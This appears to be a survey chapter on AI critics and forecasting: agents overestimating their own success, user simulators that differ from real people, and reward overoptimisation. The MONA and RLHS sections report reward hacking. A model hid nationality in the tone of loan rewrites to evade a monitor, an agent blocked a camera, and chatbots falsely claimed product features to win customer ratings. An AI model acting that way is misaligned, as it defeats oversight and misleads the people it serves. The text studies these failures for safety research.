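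## Whether a forecaster can know how well the executor will perform

The success of a research proposal or a piece of everyday advice depends on who carries it out, so a forecaster has to know something about the executor. This should be easiest when an AI agent forecasts its own success, because the forecaster and the executor are the same model. To forecast how people will do, developers often use a user simulator, a language model that plays the part of a person using an assistant.

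### Agents that forecast their own success

Kaddour and colleagues asked AI models to forecast the results of 100 software tasks, each carried out by an agent running on the same model as the forecaster. Before the work began, the forecaster could read the task and the existing code but could not run or change anything. During the work, it saw the agent's steps so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished fix.

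| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Every model greatly overestimated its success. Gemini solved 22% of the tasks, but when it reviewed the finished fixes, it estimated their chance of success at 77% on average. Its earlier forecasts were nearly all close to 100%, so they could barely separate easy tasks from hard ones.

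All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the work than after it, although they had less information. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix reassures the reviewer. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the agent might not know the exact name of an internal setting. After seeing a tidy fix, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the fix failed.

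Forecasts made during the work were no more useful. Confidence fell during 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's attempts and 97% of Claude's, but it fell by about the same amount whether the attempt succeeded or failed.

The agents' average success rates would have been better forecasts than the agents' own estimates. Forecasting an agent's true success rate p for every task gives a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.23 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. Their best scores from forecasting beforehand, reviewing the fix or searching it for bugs were worse, at 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26 respectively. However, someone has to run an agent on similar tasks to learn its success rate.

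### When a wrong forecast costs money

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested how such forecasts affect decisions. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its program worked and lost $1 if it didn't. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the contracts it could complete would average 50 cents per contract offered.

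Because the gain and the loss are equal, a model aiming to maximize profit should accept when its chance of success is above 50%. A forecast of 80% implies an average profit of 60 cents, but if the true chance is 50%, the model will earn nothing on average. The models' choices were roughly rational given their forecasts, and they did badly mainly because those forecasts were too high.

Each model could see the results of its earlier contracts. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had learned to accept only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and still earned about nothing. Turning down some contracts let Claude use its slight ability to tell which tasks it could solve, though that ability had not improved. If a model accepts 60% of the contracts it can complete and 40% of those it cannot, it earns 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10, or 10 cents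 per contract. Accepting them all would earn it nothing.

In another experiment, ten models worked on 499 software repairs and gave a new forecast after every action. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Four OpenAI models distinguished their successful repairs from their failed ones significantly better after finishing than after their first action, so the advantage that Kaddour and colleagues found for early forecasts does not hold for every model. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others. Newer models have since replaced all the models in both studies and may forecast their own success more accurately. On the single-step tasks that Barkan and colleagues also tested, more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but GPT and Llama models did not show this trend.

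### Training confidence on recorded results

An agent can also learn to forecast from its own results. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state after every action how likely it was to complete the task. The reward for a stated confidence c was

r = 1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is

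1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²,

which is highest when c equals p. For a task with a 20% chance, an honest forecast of 0.2 earns 0.84 on average, while a forecast of 0.9 earns 0.35. The agent therefore gains nothing by exaggerating.

The agent practised on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, making six attempts at each training task. Hathidara tried four variants of the reward, which reduced the average gap between confidence and observed success from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 without changing how many tasks the agent solved (about 20%). Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that success is rare. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 6% of its steps that belonged to successful attempts. That share was so low because failed attempts lasted much longer.

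Discrimination also improved, but by less. The AUROC for the first three steps of an attempt rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

An AUROC can rise because the forecaster recognises easy tasks or because it recognises good attempts at the same task. The first would not help a critic choose between plans for the same request. Hathidara separated the two and found that the ALFWorld gain came from recognising easy tasks. For attempts at the same task, the AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it, with no significant improvement. At most 20 tasks had both successful and failed attempts, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training raised the same-task AUROC by 0.07 over the first three steps.

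### What an agent's record reveals

A much larger study found that an executor's record can predict success far better than a description of the task. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 attempts by AI agents to repair software. In their main collection, forecasts based on the problem's text had an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.62. Forecasts based on how often the same agent had solved the same problem in other attempts had an AUROC of 0.97, because a given agent solved most problems either nearly every time or almost never.

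But the record could not predict which attempt at a given problem would succeed, and neither could the agent's early steps. After 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of work, when 88% of the agents in the main collection had run tests, the AUROC for attempts at the same problem was still about 0.50. This was true even for a neural network trained on pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same problem. A critic might still do better when it compares plans, because plans can differ in deliberate ways, while two attempts by the same agent may differ only by chance.

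One executor's record can also help predict how another will do. Srinivasan and colleagues compared two agents that ran the same language model in different software frameworks. On 7,102 shared problems, one solved 47% and the other 33%, but problems that were harder for one were usually harder for the other (a rank correlation of 0.67). A forecaster could use the first agent's results to guess which problems would be hard for the second, but would need some of the second agent's results to estimate its success rate.

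*Agent psychometrics* (2026) extends this idea to agents and tasks that have no record. It uses item response theory, which Balepur and colleagues used to separate the effect of a plan from the ability of the person following it. But it estimates an agent's ability from its language model and framework, and a task's difficulty from the task's features. People have no comparable specification from which to estimate their ability. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) predicts an agent's success from its model's internal activations, and a developer has no such access to a person's mind. It also averages the activations over actions the agent has already taken, so its forecast comes too late to choose a plan.

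### Simulated customers and real ones

A critic could learn about people by watching simulated people follow plans, if the simulation were accurate. Planorama's GPT-4o agent was a poor substitute for people, because the plan that worked better for the agent was often not the one that helped users more. User simulators are meant to resemble people more closely, since developers instruct them to behave like people.

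*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench. In this test, an AI agent handles requests from airline or shop customers, such as changing a flight, and a language model normally plays the customer. The researchers had three people play the customer in each task, then ran the same tasks with every simulator. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

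The simulators were more cooperative and less varied than the people. They tended to give all the details at once, while a person might mention only a first name and a return. The table compares one widely used simulator with the people.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
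| Switching to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

This made the tasks easier for the agent, which completed 63.6% of them with people and up to 77.8% with a simulator. The top figure may be partly luck, since it is the highest of 31, but the agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. Its success rate was lower with four models trained specifically to imitate users, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following the instructions for the role.

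Simulators also rated conversations too highly. When GPT-5.1 rated conversations that their human participants had also rated, it overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, and the overall score by 18%. It was slightly stricter than the participants about whether the agent had completed the task.

The results of the benchmark's automatic check, which compares the final database with the expected one, also differed from people's judgments. People judged the agent successful in 71% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Some customers may have missed a mistake in the database, while others may have accepted a correct refusal or a different solution. Developers who record results from real people therefore have to decide whether to measure success by the check or by the person's judgment.

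### Why the gap is hard to close

A more capable language model isn't necessarily a better simulator. Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, task results and ratings into an index, from 0 to 100, of how closely simulators match people. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, based on DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Across most model families, general capability did not reliably predict the score. When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a prompt describing how real customers differ from simulated ones, some of its behaviour became more realistic, but its overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

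One difficulty is that a language model knows things the person it plays does not. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compares how real and simulated users reply when an assistant challenges their stated views. Real users objected more after a challenge, but the main GPT simulator changed its behaviour far less and tended to repeat its request. Its objections depended mostly on whether the assistant was wrong, and it corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. Two Claude simulators and another GPT simulator came closer to real users. Instructing the main simulator to limit its knowledge also helped.

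A fixed correction may not remove the errors either. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the shopping tasks from τ-bench. Tests with simulated customers underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The agent's success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer.

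Existing tests of simulators can miss serious faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with a simulated user that gave one agent more favourable feedback than others. This bias changed the agents' scores and ranking, but none of the four sets of tests detected it. A critic trained on such feedback would learn the same bias.

### People who asked for medical advice

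*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that a model's abilities predict how well people will do when they use it. It reports a randomised trial with 1,298 members of the British public. Each participant read a description of symptoms, such as a persistent headache, and had to name the conditions that might explain them and choose one of five courses of action, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers in advance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches.

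| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a language model were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

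Information was lost at two points. Participants often left out important symptoms, and in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with about 95% when they received the full description. Many participants then left the relevant condition out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were correct, so participants had to choose among them without medical training.

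Simulated patients did better than people and varied much less. In choosing an action, they were either always right or always wrong across ten attempts in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. When simulated patients were 10 percentage points more accurate in one scenario than in another, people were only 2 to 3 points more accurate. For naming conditions, Bean and colleagues found no relationship between the accuracy of simulated patients and that of people. With only ten scenarios per model, these estimates are imprecise, and a moderate relationship may exist. The participants were also acting out symptoms they did not have, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, but higher scores on medical exams would not show that they do.

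### Simulators that learn from real people

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning with the help of GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The two models' accuracy differed by an average of 25 percentage points when they worked alone, but by only 5 to 9 points when people used them. People often left out part of the question, which hurt the stronger model most, and sometimes caught a model's mistakes. Training user simulators on real conversations makes them more accurate.

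The researchers then used GPT-4o as a simulated user. Without training, it made too few mistakes, and its accuracy on each question correlated only weakly with real people's (0.41 with GPT-4o as the assistant and 0.39 with Llama). Training it on real conversations about 237 questions raised the correlations on new questions to 0.63 and 0.65. But Llama's accuracy without any user already correlated with people's results at 0.61, so the trained simulator added little for Llama. The trained simulator's average error was still 15 to 17 percentage points per question, more than the difference between many pairs of plans.

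Better simulators can also produce better assistants. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small language model with different simulated users. One simulator was a language model told to act like a user, and another was that same model after training on messages from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. The same AI judges scored the assistants' conversations during training, so only the simulated users differed.

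The researchers then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn.

| Comparison | First assistant chosen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing simulator, against the original | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with the WildChat simulator, against the original | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
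| Trained with the WildChat simulator, against trained with the role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Tests with the role-playing simulator did not reveal that the assistant trained with it had failed to improve for people. When that simulator played the user, the AI judges gave the two trained assistants 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100, and the original 68.5. When the WildChat simulator played the user, the assistant trained with role-play scored 72.9 and the other trained assistant 82.5. Developers who test an assistant with the same simulator used in training can therefore mistake skill at handling that simulator for skill at helping people.

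Enlarging the WildChat simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters improved the assistant's results on a benchmark of real requests, but enlarging the role-playing simulators brought no significant gain. A larger model seems to imitate people better only if it has examples of their behaviour to learn from.

Suh and colleagues show that training an assistant with realistic simulated users can make it more appealing to people, but not that people achieve more with it. Their user study measured which replies people preferred, which may differ from what helps them. On the benchmark, training with the WildChat simulator improved creative writing and editing most. Its advantage over role-play was not significant in maths and programming, where an answer is easier to check.

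### What a critic would need to know about a person

A critic doesn't always need to know a person's skill to tell which plan is better for them. In the formula that Balepur and colleagues used, a person's chance of success depends on their skill and on the plan's difficulty and discrimination (how sharply it separates strong users from weak ones). If two plans have the same discrimination, the one with the lower difficulty is better for everyone. If their discriminations differ, the better plan can depend on the person. For example, a plan with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2 is better for highly skilled people than a plan with a difficulty of −0.5 and a discrimination of 0.5, but worse for less skilled people.

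| Person's skill | Success with plan A | Success with plan B |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12% | 44% |
| 0 | 50% | 56% |
| 1 | 88% | 68% |

The rule used in Planorama would label plan B as more helpful because its difficulty is lower. A critic trained on that label would give the strongest user the wrong plan, however well it learned.

Developers can estimate a person's skill before the person follows a new plan if they know how the person did on other tasks. If the discrimination is 1 and the person answers about half of the questions correctly, n answers give an estimate with a standard error of about 2/√n. The average Planorama user followed about 35 plans. Counting each plan as one answer, that would give a standard error of 0.34, which is small enough to tell a skill of −1 from a skill of 1. An assistant could collect these results for a regular user of a tutoring program, but it would have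 none for a stranger who asks for help with a tax form.

The critic must also know which plans suit weaker or stronger users, which requires results from different people following similar plans. Asking users to choose for themselves can't reliably replace those results, since Planorama's users did no better with the plan they had picked.

It also helps to learn what people leave out, misread or already know. An assistant can ask about some of this before it writes a plan, such as which tools the person has and whether they have done the task before. But people may not know which details matter, as the medical trial showed, so the critic also needs records of the mistakes that similar people made. Those records can exist before this person begins only if other people have already followed plans.

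Some things that decide whether an attempt succeeds can't be known beforehand, such as whether the person will miscount the letters in a name. If a plan works for someone 60% of the time, even a critic with perfect knowledge of that person will mispredict about 40% of attempts. The critic can still choose the plan more likely to succeed, which is all a developer comparing plans needs.

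## What happens when the forecast becomes the training reward

ForeCritic picked the better program 79% of the time, but the agents that wrote the programs never learned from its scores. Once a critic's score becomes the reward, training changes the plans the critic has to judge. A critic that was accurate on ordinary plans can then badly misjudge plans that a model has learned to write because they score well.

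### How choosing the top score magnifies errors

The simplest case involves no training. Suppose a model writes many plans for one request, and their true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a spread of 1. A critic gives each plan a score equal to its true value plus an independent error with a spread of 2. The scores have a spread of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24, and their correlation with true value is 1/2.24, or about 0.45. The formula that Lee and colleagues used for programs implies that this critic picks the better of two plans 65% of the time, slightly above the best result in Planorama.

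The highest of 16 draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.77. The best-scored of 16 plans therefore has an average score of 1.77 × 2.24, or about 3.9. Its true value averages only 1.77 × 0.45, or about 0.8, so four-fifths of the average score is error.

| Plans to choose from | Average score of the chosen plan | Its average true value | True value with a perfect critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
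| 16 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Choosing by score still helps, and a longer list helps a little more. A developer who knows the two spreads can correct the forecast by dividing every score by five.

### Why training does worse than selection

This result depends on the critic's errors being unrelated to what the plan says. Real critics make systematic errors, which a model can learn to exploit during training. Suppose each reassuring sentence in a plan adds 0.5 to the critic's score but lowers the plan's true value by 0.1 because it replaces a warning. If ordinary plans contain at most two such sentences, choosing among them can lose at most 0.2 of true value through this error. In training, plans with two reassuring sentences get a higher reward, so the model writes them more often and occasionally writes three or four, which raises the reward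 further. If training eventually produces a plan with twenty, that plan scores 10 points more than one with none but is worth 2 points less.

Ye and Benton give a formula for when training on a critic improves the quality that an expert would see. A small training step raises the probability of each output roughly in proportion to its advantage A, which is the amount by which its critic score exceeds the average for the same request. If R is the expert's score, the average expert score changes by about

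ΔR ≈ η × E[R × A],

where η is the size of the step and E is the average over the outputs the model currently writes. Since the advantages average zero for each request, the change is positive when the critic and the expert tend to agree on those outputs.

In the bell-curve example, the correlation stays at 0.45 however many plans the model writes. In real training, Ye and Benton found that the correlation between critic and expert fell as the model improved its score, and tended to fall fastest for the critics that were easiest to exploit. The expert's scores sometimes dropped while the correlation was still positive, so the formula is only a rough guide.

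### Scores that rise while quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the classic description of this effect, called reward overoptimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgements were expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model's outputs to score well on the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose at first and then fell.

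They measured how far the outputs had moved from the original model's by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. The large reward model's score then followed two simple curves:

- choosing the best of n outputs: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method. If α were 1 and β were 0.25 for selection, quality would peak at d = 2 and return to its starting level at d = 4.

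Choosing the best of n outputs increases d slowly. The divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d, its square root, is about 1.4 for 16 outputs and only 3.6 for a million. Reinforcement learning can increase d much further unless developers limit it, so it is easier to train past the peak of the curve.

Newer models show the same pattern. Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to write short stories, and treated scores from Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, as the expert judgement. Training directly on the expert's scores improved the stories by 39 points out of 100. Training on rewards from an untrained critic the same size as the writer achieved only 8% of this gain before the expert's scores began to fall.

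With a critic trained to predict the expert's numerical scores, the stories began to get worse within 200 steps in every round, even though the researchers updated the critic on new stories between rounds. Another critic, trained on the same amount of data but with the expert's full written assessments, allowed rounds of 800 steps and recovered the entire gain. The reasons in a written assessment may apply to new kinds of story better than a score does.

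### Foresight value and hindsight value

Human evaluators have errors that a model can exploit too. Liang and colleagues trace one of these to the forecast an evaluator has to make. A person's utility U is the sum of the rewards they receive after a conversation, with later rewards counting less:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ),

where sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is the person's action and γ is a discount factor below 1. Two averages of U can serve as feedback:

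- The foresight value is the utility expected under the person's own beliefs after the conversation.
- The hindsight value is the utility expected under a world model's predictions.

A chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing the person's beliefs, for example by claiming that a television has a feature it lacks. The false claim does not raise the hindsight value if the world model predicts the television's features without reading the conversation. Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes therefore help even when the world model is inaccurate. The model's mistakes do not depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot has no incentive to try to influence them.

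They also prove a limit on the error from showing evaluators only the first N steps of an outcome. When an evaluator compares two outcomes, the omitted steps can change the difference in utility by at most γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The proof assumes that the steps evaluators see are correct.

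### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

Liang and colleagues tested RLHS, their method of training on hindsight, in a simulated online shop. In each case, a customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and usually asks a chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see each product's price and eight features, but the customer cannot see the features. Buying nothing has a utility of 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement has a utility of −1. The utility of buying a suitable product is the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid. If the two televisions with 8K cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one has a utility of 1 and buying the other has a utility of 0.77.

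The chatbots were small Llama models. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, predicted the outcome and judged which of two conversations was better. In ordinary training, it judged at the end of the conversation. In RLHS, it was first shown whether the purchase had met the requirement. Each method used 10,000 comparisons. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B after reinforcement learning.

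| Feedback used in training | Customer's rating (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own, weaker model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, ratings rose throughout training while true utility fell. Only an unsuitable purchase has negative utility, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that did not meet their requirement. In one conversation, a chatbot trained this way recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K, although the product information did not specify that television's resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 television.

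The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop in ten of these scenarios. Half used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained with immediate feedback, and half used one trained with hindsight.

| Result for real participants | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
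| Regret rate (choosing to return the purchase) | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, much as Planorama's users could not tell which plan would help them. The chatbots had learned only from simulated customers, so the experiment is good evidence that training on simulated outcomes can improve results for people. But the researchers assigned the participants' requirements and wrote the chatbots' replies in advance, and the participants were not spending their own money. Success also depended on one fact about a product, whereas people who follow a plan have to carry out its steps.

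### When the simulator is wrong about people

The argument about distortion covers the television's features, but a simulation must also predict what the person does with the advice. That prediction must depend on the chatbot's words, since advice can help only if it changes something. The chatbot can therefore still earn reward by giving advice that works for the simulated person but not for real people.

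Suppose a simulated user succeeds with a detailed plan 90% of the time and with a short plan 80% of the time, but real people lose their place in the detailed plan and succeed with it only 50% of the time, compared with 70% for the short one. Training on the simulated outcomes would reward the detailed plan, even though nobody has misled the evaluator. Further training would push the model towards even more detailed plans, for which the simulator may be even less accurate.

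Liang and colleagues checked for such differences in their shop and found few. In ten scenarios, the simulated customer's actions matched people's 95% of the time, and its choice between two chatbots always matched the majority of 30 participants. But people have few opportunities for error when choosing among three televisions. In the medical trial described earlier, people who used a language model named a relevant condition far less often than simulated patients did. The test with a weaker world model is also inconclusive, because a less accurate simulator need not have the same systematic errors about people.

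Suh and colleagues' writing assistant provides more direct evidence. Training it with a role-playing simulator raised its scores with that simulator but did not make people prefer it. However, the study simulated conversations rather than their outcomes.

A simulation can also leave out something that matters. In one test by Liang and colleagues, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Both a $950 model and a $770 model had them, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. The simulated outcome would show that the racks were adjustable, but not that a cheaper model would also have met the customer's need. The purchase was worth 0.81 instead of 1.

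### Rewarding each action by a forecast

RLHS is designed to avoid errors of foresight, but results can also mislead if a model can influence how people measure them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses foresight to prevent this. It addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which a model takes an early action that helps it earn a high reward later without doing what its developers want.

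In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model in state s learns to choose the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + the expected sum of later rewards.

Under MONA, it learns to maximise

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward for the action and r_A is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. Later rewards never count towards an earlier action. The model can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful. A person, a hand-written rule or a learned critic can supply the forecast.

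Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In the first, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another language model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemini learned to write simple tests that a poor program could pass. Its reward was high, but its programs did badly on hidden tests. MONA used the same reward for each step but led to better programs and a lower measured reward.

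The second task was to decide on loans without using the applicant's nationality. Gemini rewrote each application to remove the nationality, then decided from the new text, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrites. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and expressed doubt about those of an otherwise identical English teacher, and the monitor didn't detect this. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions, and accuracy was about as high as it could be without that information.

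In the third task, a simple agent on a grid had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the attempt when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera and push in both boxes for a double reward, while an agent trained with MONA did not.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried replacing the overseer's forecast with a simulated outcome. In the loan task, they passed each rewritten application to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and rewarded the rewriting based on the result. The coded language soon returned, because it led the fixed copy to the profitable decision. They see this as a warning about hindsight feedback, including RLHS, and recommend basing approval on whether an action seems useful to the overseer.

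### What MONA gives up

Training with MONA does not reward a model for good strategies whose value the overseer cannot see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a mistake and later considered it brilliant. An overseer forecasting its value would probably have discouraged it. The researchers do not report a single figure for the lost capability. They advise against using MONA for current systems, whose mistakes developers can usually still detect and correct.

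Forecast quality also limits performance in the box task. When the researchers added random noise to the forecasts, the agent trained with MONA solved the task less reliably. Letting the agent also learn from rewards a few steps ahead could restore its performance, but including rewards from too far ahead brought back the camera trick.

For plans that people follow, poor forecasts could be a greater obstacle. Planorama's users preferred the more helpful plan in only about 54% of cases. Training a model on their forecasts would discourage it from pursuing strange long-term schemes but teach it little about which plans help. A critic trained on people's past results could forecast better, as long as it did not use the results of the actions it was rewarding.

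MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step, such as the false claim about the television, where a single answer misleads the customer and earns the reward. RLHS is better suited to these. MONA suits longer relationships, such as an AI tutor that sets a pupil's exercises and is rewarded for later quiz scores. If the tutor also writes the quizzes, training on results could teach it to write easy ones. A teacher's forecast of what each exercise will contribute would not reward this, as long as the teacher could recognise an exercise that was too easy.

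### Advisors that learn from what happens next

Learned critics are already useful in training, although most still depend on real results. Some write advice instead of giving scores. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Caddie, which stops an agent partway through a task and has a small language model, the advisor, write 16 pieces of advice. The agent then finishes the task once with each piece, and the advice earns a reward if the agent succeeds, which is used to train only the advisor.

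On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require evidence from several passages, the agent's success rate was 21.6% without an advisor, 23.3% with the untrained advisor and 46.9% with the trained one. The trained advisor also helped agents built on other models, raising the success rate with Kimi K3, a much stronger model, from 38.6% to 51.0%. It helped less reliably on new tasks, and on one set of web searches it lowered another model's success rate from 48.8% to 44.5%.

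This reward comes from what the agent achieved, so an advisor cannot earn it just by sounding convincing. But every piece of advice in training requires another execution. With human executors, 16 different people would have to finish the same task for each stopping point. Polezhaev and colleagues also point out that on simple tasks an advisor might learn to give away the answer, which would be a poor result for a tutor.

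An advisor can become out of date as the agent improves. ECHO, a method by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, trains both together. The agent attempts a task, the advisor writes eight diagnoses, and the agent tries again with each one. If the score rises from s₀ to s₁ on a scale from 0 to 1, the advisor's reward is

ln((1.1 − s₀)/(1.1 − s₁)).

The reward is 0.29 for an improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 but only 0.05 for one from 0.10 to 0.15, so the advisor has a stronger incentive to find the last small faults in a good attempt than to improve a poor one.

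The researchers then kept the advisor fixed while the agent continued to learn. The table shows the scores of an agent built on Qwen3-4B.

| Training method | Online shop | Household tasks | Science experiments | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advisor | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| Fixed advisor | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
| Advisor trained with the agent | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |

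On the household and science tasks, the agent did worse with the fixed advisor than with no advisor. A larger agent did worse only on the science tasks. Li and colleagues found that the agent's typical mistakes changed during training, so the old advice may have addressed problems it no longer had. A critic of plans could become outdated in the same way, even if no model exploits it. All these environments are simulated and a program can score each new attempt, so it is easy to keep the advisor current.

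### Critics that score finished work

A critic that assigns rewards comes closer to replacing execution. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained one to read a coding agent's entire attempt to fix a bug, including the finished code change, and estimate the probability that the fix works. The critic scores an attempt without running tests, but it was trained on thousands of earlier attempts labeled by running tests.

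The researchers then trained a coding agent with a reward that included the critic's score s, which lies between 0 and 1. A repair that passed the tests earned 1 + s, one that failed earned s, and an unfinished attempt earned s − 0.5. The critic could therefore change the order among successful attempts or among unsuccessful ones, but an unsuccessful attempt could never earn more than a successful one. This limits the harm the critic's errors can do.

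On SWE-bench Verified, the agent repaired 54.8% of the faults after training on both the critic's score and tests, and 51.8% after training on tests alone. The gap is 15 faults out of 500 and may be partly due to chance. With the critic's score as the only reward, the agent improved faster at first but ended up weaker than with both rewards. On four other benchmarks, training on the critic's score alone worked about as well as training on tests alone.

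| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and critic | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Critic alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated critic alone | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

This is the most encouraging result for developers who want a critic to replace execution during training. But it concerns tasks where they could already collect many executed examples, and where the available tests are themselves imperfect.

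The last row shows how much can depend on the choice of critic. Shum and colleagues compared two early critics that were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, raising the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. As training rewards, one led to steady improvement and the other made training collapse. The critic that made training collapse had an AUROC 0.095 lower and a calibration error about three times as large, so the comparison does not show which fault was responsible. Developers cannot assume that a critic good enough for choosing among plans is also safe to use as a reward.

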